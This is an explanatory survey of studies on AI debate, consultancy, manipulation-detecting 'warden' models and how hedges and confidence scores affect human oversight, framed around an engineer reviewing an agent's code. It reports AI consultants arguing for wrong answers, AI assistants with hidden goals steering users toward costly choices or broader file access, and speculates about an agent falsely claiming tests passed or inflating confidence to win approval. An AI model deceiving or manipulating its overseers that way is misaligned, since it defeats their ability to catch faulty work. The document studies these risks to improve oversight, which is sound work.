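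Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made another comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, this time with only human judges. They used similar stories, and the arguments came from either GPT-4 or skilled people, most of whom were members of New York University's debate team.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy in consultancy | Judges' accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
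| Skilled people | 74% | 84% |

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people lowered judges' accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate, consistent with Khan's curves, but neither change was statistically significant. With human debaters, judges were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, debate had no clear advantage.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily enough for judges to notice, whereas an honest consultant could not fully remove their doubts. AI systems have since been more persuasive than champion debaters in Hackenburg's experiments, so the 40% rate for human consultants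 may be a better guide to how often a dishonest AI agent could now deceive a judge.

A good track record may add to a lone AI's influence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a helpful track record made AI persuaders more successful but did not help human ones. The advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among human persuaders.

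### Judges who already have an opinion

The engineer may have designed the original retry code and so have strong views about it, whereas nobody has strong views about a science-fiction story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested judges with firm prior beliefs. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources.

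Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The small change with consultancy combines two large, opposite ones. According to the study's breakdown, consultants who were right raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and consultants who were wrong lowered it from about 61% to 37%. Judges with a wrong consultant therefore ended up with the wrong answer about 63% of the time, although many of them had held that view from the start.

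The people with mainstream views gained most from hearing an opponent. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics became more accurate in both formats, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could be due to chance. Being broadly right about a subject therefore didn't protect people from a persuasive adviser who was wrong about a detail. An experienced engineer might be similarly vulnerable on a question about a specific version of a database.

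### When nobody can verify the evidence

Khan's results depended on the quotation tool. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy fell when advisers could argue but not provide verified quotations. It was highest when they could only quote, so adding arguments made the judges less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) has a similar result for people checking facts with an AI's help. Showing them only the AI's evidence and search results helped when its verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Other kinds of help, such as showing the verdict itself, didn't do both.

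Khan and colleagues warn that without verification, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. A newer experiment suggests that debate can still help people when there is no hidden text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, using copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

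This is encouraging but weak evidence. The debate group started below 50%, so people who guessed again at random would have tended to improve. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is also a poor safeguard.

Debaters can also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies, or an early claim that might anchor the judge's opinion. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with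 a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2.

Of the four rewriting techniques, adding jargon comes closest to making a debater sound authoritative. It moved verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but none of the four had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary jargon may have a smaller effect. Because they rewrote only one side at a time, the experiment can't show whether the effects would cancel out if both debaters used the same techniques.

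Only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side, and those who did were less likely than the others to choose it (48% against 63%). Speaking order mattered more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been better judges anyway, but asking every judge to name the decisive evidence would be easy to try.

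Some arguments are too complicated for a judge to evaluate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate that mitigates it in theory by making correct answers the best strategy on average. This method doesn't guarantee that the judge can tell who is right on every question.

Moral questions may have no agreed answer. In an earlier study with an AI judge, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models could choose which side of such questions to defend. They tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described character over the one they had favoured when asked neutrally. A debate can still bring out considerations on each side, but winning it may mostly show which debater understood the judge better.

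### Code in plain view

The payments engineer can open all nine files, so the agents have no hidden information to reveal, but the engineer doesn't have time to find the fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a similar situation, in which weaker AI models judged stronger models' programs and answers to logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole task and the proposed answer, and a critic could either agree or disagree with the answer.

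Adding the critic helped in three of the five model pairings, where it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while the judge rejected right answers roughly as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible for people too. An engineer gains little from a second AI's general warning that code looks risky. An example of a payment that the code would charge twice is much more useful, because the engineer can run it.

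Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This matters to someone with ten minutes, who could read one short objection but probably not a full debate.

Good checks can also make a lone adviser safer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a check's reliability by how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 6% of the time. Rerunning the same example three times would not count as three independent checks, and many of Dissanayake's participants relied on checks much like these reruns.

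### A warning during the conversation

A second AI can watch for manipulation instead of arguing for the opposite answer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an AI "warden" that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block the other AI's messages or read its private reasoning.

In the study, 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help. The AI had a hidden goal in two of those decisions, chosen at random. Some participants had a warden for all four, and the others had none.

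| Hidden goal | Fall in the AI's success rate with a warden |
|---|---|
| Get the user to choose a fund with a high fee | 45 points |
| Get full access to the user's home folder | 39 points |
| Get the user to pitch a risky business strategy | 38 points |
| Get the user to hire the weaker candidate | 19 points (could be chance) |

Overall, the AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The first figure includes people who would have made that choice anyway, but the 35-point difference is a fair measure of the warden's effect. The warden was a weaker model than the AI it was watching. In simulations where AI models played the users, wardens no more capable than those users still cut the AI's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%.

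The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, users made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present. The warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If only one in a hundred is, the warden does more good than harm only if being manipulated is at least about 24 times as bad as rejecting good advice. Manipulation might well be that much worse when an agent asks for access to customer records, but probably not when it suggests a variable name.

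This calculation may slightly underrate the warden. In the file-access task, users who turned down an honest request typically offered narrower access, such as a single file, which a security team might prefer. But a warden that reads only the conversation would have trouble detecting a well-hidden lie. If the payments agent falsely claims that every test passed, the warden needs the test results to find out.

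### When both AIs are wrong

In Khan's debates, the researchers always assigned one side to argue for the right answer. But a second AI reviewing the payments change might make the same mistake as the first and approve the change. Even if the company ordered it to object, it might criticize the wrong part of the code.

AIs can be more convincing when they agree with each other. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people answering questions with AI help. Overall, teams that started with the right answer let an AI talk them out of it only 1.7% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, that figure rose above 10%.

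Adding more models may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-model jury from its five best AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their errors. In Carro's 2026 experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member AI panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models, but did not improve it when all the members were copies of one model. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

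The payments company could therefore use a reviewer from a different developer, but the two systems may still make the same mistakes. To check, the company could plant known faults, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for testing human reviewers, and count how many both systems miss. If each misses 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, about 4% will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 20% will get past both, and the engineer will have two confident approvals of each missed fault instead of one.

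## Do statements of uncertainty reduce misplaced trust?

The payments engineer might open the code if either agent admitted doubt, but two confident approvals give them no reason to. Models may not be able to report their uncertainty accurately, but even if they can, a statement of uncertainty helps only if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

### The calibration gap

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but its readers rarely see this number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far readers' confidence in an answer differs from the model's. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance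 that the answer was right. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

The study uses two measures. The first, calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

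A system that always states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.20. The second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. System A from the earlier example, which always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, has no calibration error but an AUC of 0.5.

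| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

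Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations thought its exam answers were more reliable than they were. The paper calls the difference between the model's calibration error and its readers' the calibration gap. Readers were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's own probabilities did this fairly well, but the explanations didn't convey that information. The paper calls this difference, measured by AUC, the discrimination gap.

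In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Each step up in stated certainty clearly raised readers' confidence. Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the answer came with only a statement of confidence. But people who read long explanations were no better at spotting wrong answers (AUC 0.54) than people who read no explanation (0.57). The engineer's page of justification may therefore gain some trust from its length alone.

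### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In the table's "matched wording" rows, the model sounded unsure when its probability was low and sure when it was high. This closed between about a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. It closed about half the calibration gap for PaLM 2, nearly three quarters for GPT-3.5, and all of it for GPT-4o mini, whose gap was already small.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement. Participants saw the different wordings regardless of the model's probability, and the researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that probability, so nobody used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's matched wording gave a calibration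 error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, a little over half the improvement in the table.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its argument. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, so they must have the same velocity afterwards. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it was unsure of this correct answer, it suggested that the velocities might differ and recommended a wrong option. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more certain or less certain. The results were similar, so invented doubts probably don't explain the whole effect.

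Participants who saw exam questions also gave their own answers, and matched wording didn't make these more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. The engineer is in a stronger position, because an overseer can send a doubtful change back without knowing how to fix it.

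### "I'm not sure, but..."

People may also respond to a hedge by checking the answer elsewhere. In *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants could do this. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that got four of the questions right. They could open its links or search the web. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

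| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Said they used their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

(The people without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% shows how often they would have agreed by coincidence.)

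First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Neither kind changed the average time per question much. People who saw impersonal hedges spent longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones (2.23 minutes versus 1.84). The difference in the first-person group was smaller and could be due to chance.

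The participants' comments suggest why the wording mattered. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question, while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%). The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, which is a commercial drawback of the wording that helped most.

Random hedges made people more accurate, apparently by sending them to other sources. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Nearly all the people without AI searched the web, and that group got 74% of the questions right. The AI got only half right, so anything that led people to rely on it less was likely to help. With a very accurate system, random hedges might do more harm than good, because most of them would be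 attached to right answers.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Because the questions had only two possible answers, their accuracy figures also show how often people accepted the AI's answer:

| | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answers | 56% | 92% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 89% |
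| Impersonal group, plain answers | 67% | 95% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 83% |

A first-person hedge left people's signal-detection sensitivity (d′) almost unchanged, at 1.26 for unhedged answers and 1.29 for hedged ones. An impersonal hedge lowered it from 1.18 to 0.91. So a hedge on a particular answer mostly made people stricter about that answer, as one would expect when hedges are placed at random. The gain in the first-person group seems to have come from greater care throughout the session. That group rejected the AI's unhedged wrong answers 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Hearing the AI admit doubt once may make people check its other answers too, though Kim and colleagues didn't set out to test this.

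First-person hedges reduced overreliance on the AI, but considerable overreliance remained. People accepted 67% of wrong answers when the AI never hedged and 48% when a wrong answer came with such a hedge. People without AI reached the same wrong answers 35% of the time.

Hedging some answers might also make the unhedged ones more believable. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was correct most of the time. But people whose AI hedged impersonally accepted unhedged wrong answers about as often as people whose AI never hedged, and people whose AI hedged in the first person accepted them less often. The study therefore didn't find this effect, although it might occur with an agent whose hedges had proved reliable for months.

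### Scores that are too high or too low

A company could replace these phrases with a standard label. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to answer ten of the puzzles correctly.

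A label counted as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and as miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a calibrated label (plausible range 18 to 23) and by 2 points after advice with a miscalibrated one (0 to 4).

This is a stricter standard than the usual one for calibration. If a well-calibrated system gives its high label to answers that are right 90% of the time, Fregosi and colleagues would count the label as miscalibrated on the other 10%. The 20-point gain comes only from labels that were high on right answers and low on wrong ones, so it is closer to an upper limit than to the gain a company should expect from good confidence scores.

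The study also compares how often people made each kind of mistake with how often they avoided it. A higher index is worse:

| | High label | Medium label | Low label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

Overconfident labels on wrong answers made people more likely to abandon their own right answers. Underconfident labels had a larger effect on this measure, because people ignored much of the good advice labeled low-confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) also reports that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one.

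The simplest explanation is that people followed the labels. Apart from the five medium ones, the labels pointed the right way on eight puzzles and the wrong way on seven, which is hardly better than chance. Participants still gave them a lot of weight, and rated advice with a high label as more useful than advice with a low one (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4). However, every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

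An agent trying to get the payments change approved could exploit this habit by giving the faulty retry code a high score. A low score on a sound change could also lead the engineer to waste the ten minutes on it.

### When a warning replaces checking

A single label for the whole page wouldn't show the engineer which claim to doubt. But Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that more detailed warnings can backfire. The 192 participants answered eight medical questions like Kim's, with help from a model that was right on four. Every participant saw the same answers from the model, but the display of uncertainty varied.

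One group saw a single score for the whole answer. A second saw "relation-level" uncertainty, a diagram of the answer's reasoning in which lines connected the main claim to the points for and against it and each point had its own score. A third saw individual words shaded red by how uncertain the model was when choosing them, and the fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

| | No display | Whole answer | Relations | Words |
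|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading single words raised people's agreement with the AI from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong and from about 83% to 89% when it was right, so there was little sign that the shading helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people about particular parts of an answer. A model can also be nearly certain which word comes next in a false sentence, and a reader may take the absence of red as a sign that the sentence is true.

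The diagram led people to check outside sources less, but it didn't raise agreement. People opened a link for 32% of questions when they saw the diagram and 56% when they were shown no uncertainty. They searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI, even though the diagram made them less confident in their own answers.

A warning can replace verification because it seems to settle the doubt that would have led someone to check. A reader who doubts a claim might open the source, but if the display already lists the arguments on both sides with a score for each, the reader can study those instead and feel that the checking is done. The same model produced the answer, the counterarguments and the scores, so an error in one may appear in all of them. Some participants who explained why they hadn't checked said that the AI had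 already summarised the key information. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin's checklist for supervising agents may have had a similar effect, since they made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

Less checking didn't noticeably lower accuracy in this experiment. The questions were hard for laypeople, and some participants who searched carefully still got them wrong. Checking less would matter more for the payments engineer, who can run the code and see whether it charges a customer twice. Reading a diagram that scores every step of the agent's argument could easily use up the time needed for that test.

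The researchers also left the model's scores uncorrected, to reflect what current systems might show. Such scores often overstate how likely the model is to be right. More accurate scores might have improved people's decisions, but they might also have reduced checking even further, because people would have had better reason to rely on the scores.

Simple hedges seem more likely to encourage checking, perhaps because they raise a doubt without appearing to settle it. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested hedges alongside citations that either supported the answer or were clearly unrelated to it. Participants checked the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. When they checked, they adopted 58% of answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

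This pilot study had only six participants. Hedging lowered the adoption of answers from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it matched. With 60 answers in each condition, those are drops of six and four answers, so the apparently larger effect on answers with unrelated citations is a difference of two answers. The averages are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that people adopted almost every unchecked answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they couldn't have told them apart without checking. The increase in checking is plausible because Kim's much larger experiment also found one, but the other figures are too uncertain to rely on.

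### The same words from a different agent

The effect of a hedge also depends on which agent uses it. In *REL-A.I* (2024), a separate project from their work on reward models, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people play a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer, so they had little to judge by except those words and their experience with the agent. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look up the answer later for no points.

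Fifty people played with two agents on the same geography questions. Both agents used moderately confident phrases most of the time, but otherwise one sounded certain and the other unsure. People relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." 20% more often when it came from the agent that otherwise sounded unsure. That phrase was an extreme case, since the average difference across all the moderate phrases was only about 5 percentage points.

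In other experiments, people relied more on the same phrase when the agent first said it was happy to help, and when the subject involved calculation, such as maths, rather than law or philosophy. A company therefore can't establish how people will interpret "fairly sure" by checking how often such statements turn out to be right. The engineer may take "I'm fairly sure the retry is safe" as a warning from an agent that normally sounds certain, but as an endorsement from one that hedges everything. People might interpret numbers more consistently, though Zhou and colleagues studied only words.

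Users also seem to dislike hedging, as do the raters who help train models. Among players, 74% were willing to work again with the agent that usually sounded certain, compared with 40% for the one that usually sounded unsure.

### Where the hedge falls and what people do next

A statement of uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears mostly on wrong answers or prompts them to do a check that is good at finding errors. Otherwise, it only makes people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong.

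Suppose, as before, that the engineer reviews 100 changes, 20 of them faulty. Without hedges, the engineer approves 9 of the faulty changes and rejects 8 of the sound ones. The agent then hedges on 25 changes. If the hedges are random, they fall on 5 faulty changes and 20 sound ones. If they are well placed, they might fall on 15 faulty changes and 10 sound ones. The engineer could reject every hedged change, or check each one so thoroughly that no mistake remains, and in both cases treats the other 75 as usual.

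| | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 9 | 8 |
| Random hedges, all rejected | about 7 | 26 |
| Well-placed hedges, all rejected | about 2 | 17 |
| Random hedges, all checked | about 7 | 6 |
| Well-placed hedges, all checked | about 2 | 7 |

Rejecting hedged changes lowers the engineer's sensitivity from 1.41 to 0.87 if the hedges are random and raises it to 2.01 if they are well placed. Checking the hedged changes helps in both cases, but with random hedges it helps no more than a spot check of 25 randomly chosen changes, which is roughly the effect Kim's hedges had.

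*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested well-placed and badly placed hedges on people. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses one from 24 similar pieces. In the main comparison, 210 participants took the place of the person describing the piece and judged whether the AI had picked the right one. Most of them couldn't see the board.

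When people had only the AI's ordinary messages, which often just repeated the instruction, they accepted 78% of wrong choices and couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. In another version, the AI described each piece precisely and hedged on choices the researchers knew were wrong. People then accepted 36% of wrong choices and still accepted 74% of right ones. Some of this improvement came from the precise descriptions, which gave people something to compare with what they had asked for.

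When the researchers instead placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which only weakly predicted its mistakes, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The participants were judging recordings, so they couldn't try to settle their doubts by asking the AI questions. In a live conversation, even a badly placed hedge might lead someone to ask a useful question.

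For the payments agent, a hedge that names a specific risk would be better than a general admission of doubt. "I'm not sure this is safe" gives the engineer a reason to reject the change. "I haven't tested what happens if the bank replies after the retry has started" suggests a test that could reveal the fault. The engineer could run that test even if the agent's overall confidence was poorly calibrated.

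A company can also use confidence scores without showing them to its reviewers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI fact-checker whose scores were fairly well calibrated was right on 87.7% of sentences. Showing people its explanations, verdicts and scores led to overreliance. The researchers then used the scores to divide the work, leaving the AI to judge the sentences it was confident about and sending the other 280 of the 1,918 to people. On those 280, people's majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI's. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving people the AI's search results and evidence, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%. The payments company could similarly use its agent's scores to decide which changes get an hour of review instead of ten minutes, without showing the scores to the engineer, who might treat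 a high one as a reason to approve.

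## Can an AI's stated uncertainty be relied on?

Sending doubtful changes to a slower review works only if the agent's confidence scores are low on the changes that turn out to be faulty. The fact-checker's scores in the last experiment were fairly accurate, but that was one system doing one task. Four studies from 2026 tested the confidence that other models state, in numbers or in words.

### Percentages

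In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The sets covered trivia, school science, reading comprehension, logic problems from a law-school entrance test, spotting invented answers, and life expectancy. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

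The gap varied with the questions. Models were overconfident on the logic problems, where they got only 58.6% right, and underconfident on science and reading, where nearly all the models did very well. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real chance from US life tables.

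| Margin allowed | Average stated chance | Average real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people. It appears whenever confidence doesn't fall enough as questions get harder. The 9-point average gap therefore depends partly on the questions, and a harder set would have produced a larger gap. The payments engineer most needs a warning on difficult changes, where the agent's confidence is likely to be furthest above its accuracy.

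On life expectancy, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error, at 0.025. Claude Haiku 3 had the highest, at 0.267, because it stated 79.8% confidence in guesses that had a 53.0% chance of being right. The models may have seen the life tables in training, so the good results might not carry over to less familiar subjects.

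Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two more recent models in September 2026, on 99 trivia questions. They compared the confidence a model stated along with its answer with a common alternative, which is to ask the same question three more times and count how often the answer comes back the same. (AUC is again the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.)

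| | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| AUC, stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| AUC, agreement with three more answers | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Wrong answers repeated all three times | 2 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

These are good results for stated confidence, but they rest on a total of 17 wrong answers. The last row suggests that asking an agent the same question again is an unreliable check, because a model with a mistaken belief tends to repeat it. The engineer could get the same wrong assurance about the retry code four times.

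Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and varied the wording of the question about its reliability, for example by asking for the chance that it was wrong instead of right. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% cut-off. If the payments company sends every change below 80% to a longer review, whether some changes get that review will depend on how the question is worded.

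An agent's page of justification contains many claims, so a confidence score for each would be more useful than one for the whole page. In a small test, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about the lives of 20 people and gave its confidence in each. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. The model's confidence averaged 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones. The difference is in the right direction, but few readers would check a claim because its score was 83% rather than 92%.

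### What "very likely" is worth

Agents usually express uncertainty in words, and a phrase can suggest a very different level of confidence to a reader than it corresponds to in the model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier research. They then calculated the number for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right.

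| Phrase | People's reading | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 92% | 100% |
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

There is some reason to doubt the table's individual values, which, taken literally, imply that an answer GPT-4o calls "very likely" is probably wrong and that one it qualifies with "I think" is more likely to be right. The values come from one set of questions, and several phrases, including "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume", share exactly the same value. The value of zero for "likely" also looks more like the result of a few unlucky examples than a stable habit.

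The broader finding is better supported. One test used school maths problems and gave each of GPT-4o's confidence phrases the numerical value people take it to mean. These values were worse than guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.41). Fitting the values to the model raised the AUC to about 0.6, which is still poor.

If a model used uncertainty phrases in its own way but consistently, a company could learn what level of confidence each phrase stood for. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by sampling more answers to the same question and counting the share that didn't contradict it. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence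 over one batch of questions and used the average to predict the model's confidence wherever the phrase appeared in another batch.

The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points when both batches came from the same set of questions, and by 12 to 29 points when they came from different sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 to 26 points. A dictionary compiled from an agent's database work could therefore be badly wrong about its work on payments.

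Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors (8 and 12 points), but its phrases all accompanied nearly the same level of confidence, so a reader who ignored them would have lost little information.

For most models, the order of phrases from least to most confident stayed roughly the same across tasks. Much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and plain statements. When Liu and Cohan left out the plain statements, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An overseer would probably do best to treat any hedge as a reason to check the claim, without reading much into the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

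Their measure doesn't catch mistakes that a model repeats every time, which Meyer's results show can happen. The model would count as highly confident, so stating the mistake without hedging would count as faithful.

### Rewarding honest odds

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities by scoring them against the truth. The usual tool is the Brier score. For a stated probability q, with y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

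Brier score = (q − y)²

A lower score is better, and a model's overall score is the average over its answers. Suppose an answer really has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest figure has the best expected score for any true probability p, because the expected score equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where q is the stated probability. The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome y, and the true probability were 70%, the average penalty would be 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating 70%.

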